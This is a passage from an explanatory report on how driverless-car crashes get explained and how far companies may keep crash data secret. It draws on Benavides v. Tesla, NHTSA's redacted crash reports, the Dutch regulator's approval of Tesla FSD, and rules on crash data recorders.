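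If a driverless car hit a homeowner's wall as Waymo's car hit the pole in Phoenix, the homeowner could argue that driving into a wall is an obvious malfunction and might never need to see any software. A utility company could not make the same claim for its pole, because the directive only compensates individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A claim over the first impact in the Cruise crash would be harder to prove, because another driver had thrown the woman into the car's path. Her lawyers would probably have needed the logs to argue that the software had reacted badly.

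The presumptions also give the company a reason to explain what its software did, since a convincing explanation is one of the best ways to rebut them. An insurer that has compensated the victim can bring the claim in the victim's place, so a good explanation may be worth a lot of money even when the victim no longer needs one.

The directive will take time to have much effect. Cars placed on the market by December 9, 2026 generally remain under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable rules on disclosure. A software update that substantially changes such a car may bring it under the new directive because, under its preamble, a substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market. Member states have until the same date to write the new directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person normally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company,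 although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

### Discovery in the United States

US courts already let a claimant ask a company for almost anything relevant to the case during discovery, the stage before trial when the two sides exchange evidence. To protect a trade secret, the company can ask the judge for a protective order, which may even forbid disclosure.

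*Ibarra v. Future Motion, Inc* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the test for when a company must disclose a trade secret to a claimant. The company first has to show that the information is secret and that disclosing it might be harmful. The claimant then has to show that the information is relevant and necessary, and the judge weighs the need against the harm. Future Motion makes electric skateboards, and the claimant wanted several versions of its source code to see how and why it had changed a warning to riders over the years. An explanation of one accident would not have answered that question, so the claimant had a better reason than most to demand code.

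Protective orders can set more than one level of secrecy. When Tesla asked a California court to seal parts of a filing, it described two levels, "Confidential" and "Highly Confidential — Attorneys Eyes Only". As its name suggests, the stricter level can prevent lawyers who know why a crash happened from telling their injured client.

Keeping secrets out of public court records is harder. In *Thompson v. Tesla Motors Inc et al* (2023), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada approved a protective order that both sides had agreed on, but added that any request to seal court filings had to meet the appeals court's usual standards. Those standards require compelling reasons for sealing material closely connected to the merits of a case.

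### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known recent dispute over crash data concerned a recording, not source code. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot needs a human driver to supervise it, but the crash raises much the same questions about evidence as one involving a driverless car.

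After a serious crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a "snapshot" of data from its cameras and other systems. Tesla can turn this data into a video showing what the software detected and what it planned to do. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers and that the car had apparently never sent a snapshot.

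This was wrong, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) recounts. In 2024, the plaintiffs got the car's computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that a hacker known as greentheonly found the files within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents.

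The video made from the snapshot showed the car detecting a parked vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, then planning a path straight through the vehicle. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video helped Tesla because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed the car failing to warn McGee that the road was ending. An accurate record of what the software did could not settle who was to blame.

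The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla's radar log would prove the car had detected the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet away. Detection at that distance would support a quite different explanation of the crash than detection at 170 feet. By a rough calculation that ignores any delay, a car traveling at 62 mph and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 180 feet to stop. Braking from 170 feet would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph, while braking from 350 feet would have stopped the car with plenty of room. Tesla's position, however, was that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, overriding the system.

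The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule in their favor without a trial, or at least to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective. Bloom refused. She did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, and the plaintiffs had received it in time to prepare for trial. She found that Tesla had been negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining, evaluating and testing the data.

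Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) accuses Tesla of systematically withholding evidence. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from a Tesla software engineer that someone at the company had probably acted deliberately to delete its central copy of the data. The testimony is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not establish who deleted the data or whether they meant to keep it from the family.

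The new European directive might have led to a different result. It presumes a defect when a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, and its text does not require bad faith. A European court could therefore have presumed that Autopilot was defective even if Tesla's failure to disclose the data was an honest mistake, at least until the data was found.

But the court would first have had to know that the data existed. The plaintiffs could prove that it did only because the police had kept the car's computers and someone outside Tesla could read them. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. A presumption against companies that withhold evidence will not help much if a company can say it has nothing and nobody can check. A requirement to record and keep the data would make it harder for a company to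 say that.

### The verdict and what followed

Tesla had argued that the driver alone was responsible. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that Bloom largely rejected that argument and let the main defect claims go to a jury. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. According to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025), Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement.

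The missing data may have cost Tesla more at trial than in sanctions. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant when it asked for a new trial, but a person who knew the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. Nobody can tell how much of the award reflects the jury's view of Tesla's conduct in the lawsuit rather than its view of Autopilot.

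Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award had no legal basis because the jury considered the driver primarily responsible. A group led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supported Tesla, warning that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features not standard in the industry. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer.

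Most people in the plaintiffs' position never reach a public trial. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister say they refused Tesla's offer of a lot of money for a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Electrek reports that Tesla has settled a series of cases since the verdict, including one in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death. Victims who settle may get compensation sooner, and their lawyers may already have seen the crash data, but other road users learn nothing from a confidential settlement.

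## What may a company keep from the public after telling the regulator?

A company can settle a lawsuit and keep its explanation private by agreement. It has less choice about answering a regulator, but it can ask the regulator to keep the answers confidential.

In the United States, most public information about crashes involving automated driving comes from reports that NHTSA orders the companies that make or operate the technology to file. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

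The company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to the hospital, if an airbag deployed, or if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person. For an automated driving system, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Most minor crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, a May 2026 notice, sought approval to keep collecting the reports for three more years.

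NHTSA lets companies claim that three of the answers are confidential business information:

- the name or version of the automation system
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the roads and conditions the system is meant for (the "operating area" below)
- the narrative, a written description of the crash

NHTSA publishes everything else because police reports and its own crash databases already make that kind of information widely available. It told companies in advance that it would publish this information and gave them no assurance of secrecy.

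To claim confidentiality, a company ticks a box beside the answer. In the narrative, it must also bracket the words it wants to hide. It then sends its reasons to NHTSA's chief counsel. NHTSA asks companies to keep their claims narrow and warns that it may reject them, and a court can review the result if someone sues for the records. But the reporting software automatically removes the marked text from the public version, so the company's claim takes effect before NHTSA or a court reviews it.

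### How much do companies redact?

Electrek found that Tesla files about 85 percent of the industry's reports on driver-assistance systems, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and withholds the narrative in 99.9 percent of them, leaving roughly four crashes with a public description. Almost no other automaker redacts its reports this heavily. Tesla's large share of the reports doesn't show that its system is more dangerous, since its customers probably drive many more miles with driver assistance on.

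Among companies running driverless cars, including Waymo and Zoox, Tesla was for most of a year the only one to fully redact every crash narrative. In May 2026, it released all 17 of its robotaxi narratives. According to Electrek, most of the crashes were not the software's fault, though a few were concerning. So Tesla had been hiding information that mostly helped it. The release also weakens the claim that a crash narrative is always a valuable secret.

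Tesla still withheld all three answers after two fatal crashes that came to light in 2026. In one, a Model 3 was traveling at 104 mph on a road that Tesla categorized as a street. Electrek reported that Tesla had confirmed driver assistance was on, but the public could not tell whether it was Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD). The other crash involved a Model X in Moraine, Ohio. Tesla did not lack evidence to explain that crash, since it had the car's event recorder data, remote data, video and the police report, which Electrek described as one of the most complete records in the file.

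The most obvious question about the first crash is whether the driver or the system set the speed of 104 mph. A driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator, as Tesla said the driver did in the Key Largo crash. One sentence could answer the question without describing any software.

The redactions matter in less serious crashes too. A 2026 Tesla Model Y turned left at 24 mph into a pickup that had the right of way, injuring three people. Electrek could report the speed, the turn and the point of impact from the public fields. But those fields don't show whether the car failed to detect the pickup, predicted that it would slow down, or turned because the driver steered it.

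Consumer Reports (2026) supported extending the reporting program but objected to redacting crash narratives, because researchers and the public can use the narratives to understand how crashes happen. Most narratives describe events and not their causes, so publishing them would not fully explain the crashes, but it would at least let outsiders see which ones need a full explanation.

### What are Tesla's reasons?

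Tesla gave its reasons in letters asking NHTSA to keep its answers in investigations confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), dated November 21, makes several arguments:

- The answers reveal what Tesla's software can do, how its vehicles operate and send data, and which data they capture.
- They also reveal how Tesla finds and investigates incidents. Competitors could use all this to improve their own software and investigations without spending the time and money that Tesla did.
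- "Nefarious actors" could use the information to smear Tesla's brand.
- Tesla keeps such information private, and NHTSA has a long history of treating it as confidential.
- Some of the material contains vehicle identification numbers, which could identify people.

Tesla asked for secrecy "in perpetuity", and its December 2025 *Request for Confidential Treatment* for data on 22 reported crashes used much the same wording.

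The argument about data collection and investigative methods is reasonable. A list of every signal the car records would help a rival build a better logging system, and nobody needs the whole list to understand one crash. The argument about identification numbers is also reasonable, but it only justifies removing the numbers. Accurate information about crashes may well damage a brand and hurt sales, but that doesn't make it a trade secret, which has to be valuable because competitors don't have it. Software from 2025 will probably be of little use to a competitor in 2040, so it is hard to see why the secrecy should be permanent.

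Courts have mostly accepted Tesla's position. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. In 2019, the Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The agency must also show that it can foresee harm from releasing the information.

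*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA to obtain Tesla crash data. Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. In 2026, a federal judge ruled that the versions and narratives in the data were confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm. The judge also ruled that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the operating-area data would cause such harm (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026).

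A competitor that knew which versions crashed most could guess which of Tesla's changes had worked. But buyers and regulators also want to know how well a driving system works. FOIA's exemption depends on confidentiality and harm, and does not require the judge to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the company's loss.

A separate FOIA ruling explains why a claim of secrecy may succeed even when some of the information is already public. According to the Justice Department's summary, *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), the judge accepted that competitors could combine public data with the requested data to learn something more damaging. Tesla's confirmation that the public data was accurate could also be informative. The effect is real, but it has the awkward result that a company's argument for withholding the rest gets stronger as outsiders learn more about a crash.

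Sometimes the public gets nothing from the company. NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's FSD performs in fog, glare and other conditions that reduce visibility. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire response, so no public version existed. But NHTSA later published its own summary of the investigation, which covered nine incidents, one of them fatal. The summary discusses whether the software detects reduced camera visibility, without including any code. A regulator can therefore explain a problem to the public even when it can't publish the company's documents.

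### Why won't the Dutch regulator publish its evidence?

European regulators have to approve driver-assistance systems before companies can sell them. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's FSD, which still requires a human driver to supervise. RDW first called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" and later "at least as safe", but published no data to support either statement. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes what RDW's general manager told Reuters: "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively."

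Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* draws on emails the news agency obtained through a public-records request. Tesla had been pressing RDW for secrecy since late 2024. In April 2025, a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and wrote that Tesla could not provide more information until this was clarified. RDW answered that manufacturers can always ask for an exemption from disclosure.

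RDW told Reuters that releasing details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets and that it had to protect manufacturer-specific information. It denied withholding anything at Tesla's request and said it made its own decisions about trade secrets. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during the approval process, and that the agency tries to be as transparent as the law allows. Regulators in six other European countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, also cited trade secrets when they refused to release data.

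Oliver Carsten, a professor of transportation safety at the University of Leeds who has helped write European rules on automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason why the details of RDW's tests and Tesla's performance could not be public. Frank Mutze of the European Transport Safety Council, an advocacy group, objected that the public had to trust that the authorities had "done their homework". The council had already sent RDW detailed concerns in its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026).

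The experts have the better case. RDW never explained how its test results could reveal Tesla's design. If it published that FSD had stopped for a pedestrian in 97 of 100 trials at 50 km/h, a competitor would learn how well the system performed but not how to build it. RDW may have a better reason to withhold technical documents that Tesla wrote. RDW's own test method is hardly Tesla's secret, though publishing the exact scenarios could let companies tune their software to pass them.

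Secrecy also makes it harder to tell how independent the review was. RDW told Reuters that it had done its own testing and had not relied on Tesla's statistics, but its published explanation describes checking Tesla's data and statistical analysis. Both could be true if RDW ignored Tesla's published figures and checked a different set. In October, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla had pushed RDW to scale back the review and objected to a €365,000 bill. This doesn't show that RDW gave in, and publishing the tests would be the easiest way to show that it didn't.

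Tesla publishes results that favor it. Before the EU vote on wider approval, it announced that cars using FSD in five European countries had been in 12 collisions between April and August, compared with 627 for manually driven vehicles, according to Reuters. To interpret these numbers, a reader needs to know how far each group drove, on which roads, and what counted as a collision. Norway's road authority told Reuters that the RDW data it had reviewed differed from what Tesla publishes on its website, and it has told drivers that Tesla's figures make the cars look safer. When a company advertises its safety record, the regulator has a stronger reason to publish its own figures.

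### Can an explanation of legal compliance be secret?

The dispute over Tesla's Cybercab concerns a whole type of vehicle rather than a crash. Tesla began commercial service with the car, which has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. US automakers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla had certified that the Cybercab met every applicable federal safety standard. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wanted to know how much Tesla had relied on its own judgment that certain standards did not apply to the car. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Tesla has a lot to gain from this approach, because an official exemption would limit how many Cybercabs it could build.

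NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with up to $139 million in penalties at stake, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*. They include questions about mirrors, turn signals that switch off when the steering wheel turns back, a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes, and whether Tesla used temporary controls for certification. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that Tesla's public answer was one sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information.

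Some of the file may well deserve protection, such as test data or drawings of the braking system. But Tesla's answers presumably also include its reading of the law, such as why a rule about a foot control does not apply to a car without one. Other companies have to follow the same rules, and people who share the road with the car have an interest in knowing how Tesla interprets them, even if a competitor might like to copy the argument. NHTSA could ask Tesla to separate its legal reasoning from its engineering data and publish the reasoning.

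### Waymo's lawsuit against California

Waymo publishes its crash narratives, but it has gone to court to keep other information secret. To get a permit for its driverless service, it had to describe its operations to California's DMV. Someone requested the permit application under the state's public-records law and challenged the redactions. The DMV left Waymo to seek a court order itself, and Waymo sued in January 2022.

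In *Waymo v. California DMV* (2022), a Sacramento judge granted a preliminary injunction that kept the disputed passages secret. They covered how Waymo's cars recognize and handle certain conditions, when the cars hand control to a human, how Waymo supports the fleet, and how it deals with collisions and with cases where the automation switches off. In deciding whether to grant such an order, a judge considers whether the company is likely to win and which side would suffer more harm from a wrong decision. The second factor favors secrecy because a court can release a document later but can't undo its publication.

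The person who requested the records had the most reason to argue for publication but never intervened in the case, so the ruling is weak evidence that everything in those passages was a trade secret. The ruling also concerned general descriptions of how the system and the company work, rather than an explanation of why a particular car had hit something.

### Can the US government force publication?

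The Fifth Amendment sets some limits on what the government can publish, because it forbids taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, and that publishing one can destroy its value.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get approval for its pesticides. Whether the agency owed it anything for disclosing the data depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted it:

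| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Disclosure of health and safety data, with limited exceptions | No |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the conditions and could decide whether approval was worth the disclosure. Even for the middle period, it could only claim compensation afterwards and could not stop the agency. The 1978 law opened health and safety data to the public but generally kept manufacturing processes secret. This distinction is close to the one between explaining an outcome and disclosing a design.

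A regulator of driverless cars should therefore tell companies, before they submit information, which parts it will publish. NHTSA has done this for most of its crash form. If it announced that future crash narratives would be public too, companies would find it harder to argue that they had expected secrecy. Publishing old narratives that it had agreed to keep confidential would be riskier.

Advance notice of disclosure may not always be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, although the companies knew the rule in advance. The state offered little in return beyond permission to keep selling a legal product. California has a stronger position with robotaxis because it grants permits for them, while NHTSA's position is less certain because carmakers certify their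 own vehicles. But a short account of a crash reveals much less of commercial value than a full list of ingredients.

Companies can also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In *xAI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, argued that a California law, AB 2013, took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, with details such as where the data came from, approximately how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material.

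In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continued, without making a final decision on the law. xAI had argued largely in general terms that datasets can be trade secrets and hadn't shown what was distinctive about its own. AB 2013 requires companies to disclose something about their design, which is more sensitive than the reason for one crash. If a company can't block that disclosure without identifying a specific secret, a blanket objection to explaining crashes should be even harder to sustain.

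### Europe's rule for source code

The EU's AI Act lets authorities see more than the public can. Under Article 74, a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, can get the source code of a high-risk AI system if it gives reasons. It must also need the code to assess whether the system complies with the act, and it must have exhausted testing and checks based on the company's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

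Article 78 requires the authority to protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. The authority may request only the data it strictly needs, and must keep that data secure and delete it when it is no longer needed. The exceptions come from the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects, for example, people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

This arrangement is sensible for code, but it doesn't give the public an explanation. An authority could read the code, find the fault and still have to work out how much it may publish. These provisions also don't apply directly to cars, so they would not have settled the argument over RDW's tests.

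### What could NHTSA publish safely?

An outcome-level explanation needs some information from each of the three fields that companies can redact in the United States, but it doesn't always need the exact answer given in each field.

| Field | Why an explanation needs it | What it might reveal | What NHTSA could publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative | To establish what the system and any driver did | Occasionally, internal values or methods | Everything except those details |
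| Software version | To find other crashes with the same software | Which versions crash more often | A code that stays the same for each version |
| Operating area | To establish whether the system was meant for that road | Almost nothing about the design | The yes-or-no answer |

Whether a car was within its operating area is the easiest case, because neither answer would help a rival write software. For the Model 3 that was doing 104 mph, the answer would raise questions about the system's limits if it was "yes", or about why the system was on if it was "no".

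Whether Tesla may withhold the software version is a harder question. Tesla's customers can see which version their own cars run, so its name is not much of a secret. Tesla wants to hide the link between a version and its crashes. If NHTSA replaced each name with a code, researchers could still check whether one version had an unusual number of similar crashes and whether those crashes stopped after an update. A rival might work out some of the codes from the dates of the crashes and the software releases. It would then learn something about how well Tesla's updates had worked, but not how Tesla had made them.

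A narrative can usually be public if the company writes it for publication. For the left-turn crash, an invented example might read: "The system detected the pickup but predicted that it would slow down, and began the turn. The driver did not intervene." This would explain a good deal while revealing less about Tesla's software than the NTSB revealed about Uber's. If the company also wanted to give NHTSA the predicted speed or a confidence score, it could put brackets around the number to mark it as confidential.

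NHTSA's instructions already require companies to bracket the specific words they consider confidential. When a company brackets an entire narrative, including the weather and the direction of travel, NHTSA could reject the claim and ask for a narrower one.

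## Who can check an explanation while the design stays secret?

Even if NHTSA published every crash narrative in full, readers would have only the company's word for what its software did. To check the explanation, someone outside the company has to compare it with the evidence, some of which is secret. There are several ways to let a few trusted people see the secret evidence on everyone else's behalf, and all of them depend on what the car recorded.

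### What does the car's recorder keep?

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from UNECE, the UN commission whose vehicle rules apply in much of the world, covers data such as the change in the car's speed, whether its anti-lock brakes were active and whether its airbag warning lamp was on. An investigator can learn a good deal about the collision from these data, but nothing about how driving software classified whatever was in front of the car.

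A crash may leave no recording. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report by the research company TRL for the UK government, point out that crash recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may not be severe enough.

The UN has therefore developed a separate recorder for automated driving, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). It logs the times of events such as the system taking control, detecting a collision, suffering a serious fault or beginning an emergency maneuver. The log can establish whether the system or a person was driving, which can affect who is liable. In Britain, for example, if the system was in control, the company legally responsible for it would be liable and the person in the car would not.

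A collision also triggers more detailed recording of the car's movements and sensor data. According to working papers summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafting group agreed in spring 2026 to require camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

In Tempe, that would have covered the whole period from when the radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The images would have shown her pushing a bicycle across the road, but not that the software kept changing her label and discarded her earlier positions each time. Chen and Hynd write that the detailed data help answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS [automated driving system] respond?" To explain a misclassification, an investigator also needs the labels and predicted paths. Without them, the Tempe recording would fit a car that never detected the woman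 as well as one that detected her but predicted she would stay in the next lane.

A recorder can also miss brief events if it samples too slowly. For the next version of the ordinary event data recorder, the UN group chose 10 samples a second over 2, although industry objected to the burden. At 2 samples a second, a car going 20 meters per second travels 10 meters between samples. The Uber software's plan to steer around the woman lasted only about 0.3 seconds, so a recorder sampling at that rate could have missed it.

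A recorder that runs only when triggered may also miss events without a collision, such as Waymo's school bus violations. In March 2026, the UN group was still discussing what counts as a near miss and how recording near misses would improve safety.

Carmakers pay for the recorders. CLEPA, the trade association for Europe's car-parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that requiring companies to keep non-essential data would inflate cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. Crash data takes up too little space for this objection to be convincing, but the objection is stronger against recording near misses, because they are far more common.

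Under the UN's guidance, the data must also be retrievable through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). Manufacturers would have to supply the information needed to interpret the data, according to the law firm Sidley (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs needed experts to recover the crash data from the car's computers. With a standard interface, they might have read at least part of it within days of getting the computers back.

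### Recording the reasons as well

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. In a car, the internal state would include labels and predicted paths. No law requires cars to have such a recorder, but it would be much more useful than a basic DSSAD for explaining a misclassification. It would also reveal more of the design, so the company would have a better case for restricting who can read it.

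Winfield also led the group that wrote the engineering association IEEE's 2021 standard, IEEE 7001. It grades an autonomous system's transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At level 3 for users, a person can ask the system why it just did something, which is close to an outcome-level explanation. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a situation they describe, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

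The separate grades suit companies with trade secrets, since a car could score 5 for investigators and 2 for the public. But the standard is voluntary, and a high grade shows only that the system offers explanations, not that they are true.

### Independent investigators

The NTSB gets much of its technical help from the companies it investigates. Under its party system, it invites organizations whose staff or products were involved in an accident to contribute experts. A carmaker's engineers may help decode the car's data, for example, while an NTSB investigator leads the work. Lawyers, insurers, victims and victims' families can't take part. The parties may propose conclusions, but the NTSB writes the analysis and determines the probable cause. Taxpayers fund the agency, and the companies pay their own staff.

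NTSB investigators can see trade secrets without automatically making them public. Federal law lets the agency publish a trade secret when necessary to protect health and safety, normally after the company has had a chance to comment. Its Tempe reports, for example, include Uber's labels and braking limits but no code.

If a company refuses to cooperate, the NTSB can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. It can also remove a company from an investigation, as it did in 2018 after Tesla released information about a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, before the NTSB had verified it. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. The NTSB finished the investigation anyway and published its findings in 2020.

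A company may steer an investigation away from its own mistakes. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, an NTSB-commissioned study of aviation investigations, raised this concern and recommended making more use of outside experts. The Tempe investigation is somewhat reassuring, because the NTSB relied on Uber's data and still criticized the company severely. But Uber ran the replay that supposedly showed its newer software would have prevented the crash. An investigator who could run the software independently could have checked that result.

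The NTSB also can't investigate most road crashes, and it has no power to order changes. In 2017, it recommended that six carmakers stop drivers from using driver-assistance systems in conditions the systems weren't designed for. By early 2020, five had replied, but Tesla had not.

Britain has legislated for a more specialized system. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, government inspectors will investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Like the NTSB, they are supposed to find out what went wrong, not who is to blame. They will be able to demand information and enter premises, and obstructing them will be a crime. The act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold required safety information, which would cover much of what Cruise did.

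The inspectors have no track record yet. Chen and Hynd wrote in May 2025 that the government had not yet finalized the detailed rules under the act, and that a tested specification for crash data would be essential before companies deploy the vehicles. The government aims to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### Oversight before anything goes wrong

An accident investigator starts without an explanation, usually after someone has been hurt. New UN rules would require a company to explain in advance why its system is safe. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE's vehicle forum approved the rules in June, calling them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

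The company must write a safety case, which Sidley describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. It must also monitor its cars on the road, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. The rules contain few hard numbers, and one requirement is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass/fail tests.

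A safety case makes it easier to judge an explanation. Suppose a company has claimed that its cars reliably recognize pedestrians outside crosswalks, and one of the cars hits such a pedestrian. The company then has to explain why a specific claim turned out to be wrong, and the regulator can ask what evidence the company had for it. Chen and Hynd expect regulators to use DSSAD data to check whether a company's safety claims are valid. However, the company writes the claims and carries out the first investigation, so a vague safety case would be hard to contradict.

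The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles that show how a regulator can examine a design without taking all of it away. They divide the company's documents into three parts:

- A brief description of the system, which becomes part of the approval.
- A formal package for the approval authority. It includes the outline of the software's architecture, and a list of every input with a description of how it affects the car's behavior. The authority must keep the package available for at least 10 years after production ends.
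- Confidential analysis of how the system handles hazards and failures. The company keeps this material for the same 10 years, but has to let the authority inspect it, for example at the company's own engineering site.

The authority also has to make spot checks and run tests to verify that the company built what the documents describe. A company that refuses to cooperate can't get approval to sell the car. The main gap is that the rules open the confidential material to inspection "at the time of the ADS type-approval", when nobody knows what questions a future crash will raise. Letting investigators inspect it after a crash would be more useful for explaining what happened.

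The UN rules are not in force yet. UNECE's forum adopted them in two votes because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle rules. The 1958 agreement lets a car made in one member country be sold in the others without further checks. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of that agreement's 62 members voted, all in favor. The United Nations (2026) sent the members the regulation on July 30, and it will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

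The United States belongs only to the other agreement, from 1998. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start incorporating the rules into its national system but can give notice that it is unable to. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt the UN text. Federal law requires US vehicle standards to be specific and objective, but a safety case is flexible by design. US carmakers also certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA has no approval to refuse.

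Congress may change some of this. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which Sidley says would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. That could help if NHTSA gained the power to demand explanations. But after the Cruise crash, California's DMV took the cars off the road by suspending a state permit. If the new law removed that power without giving NHTSA an equivalent, companies would have less reason to explain themselves. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

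The Trump administration is also developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It is looking for older rules to drop as well, and Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) notes that NHTSA asked in January which of its standards no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose. Clear rules about behavior would make it easier to show that a car did something wrong, but they would not by themselves require the company to explain why.

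### Can a company's own auditor be independent?

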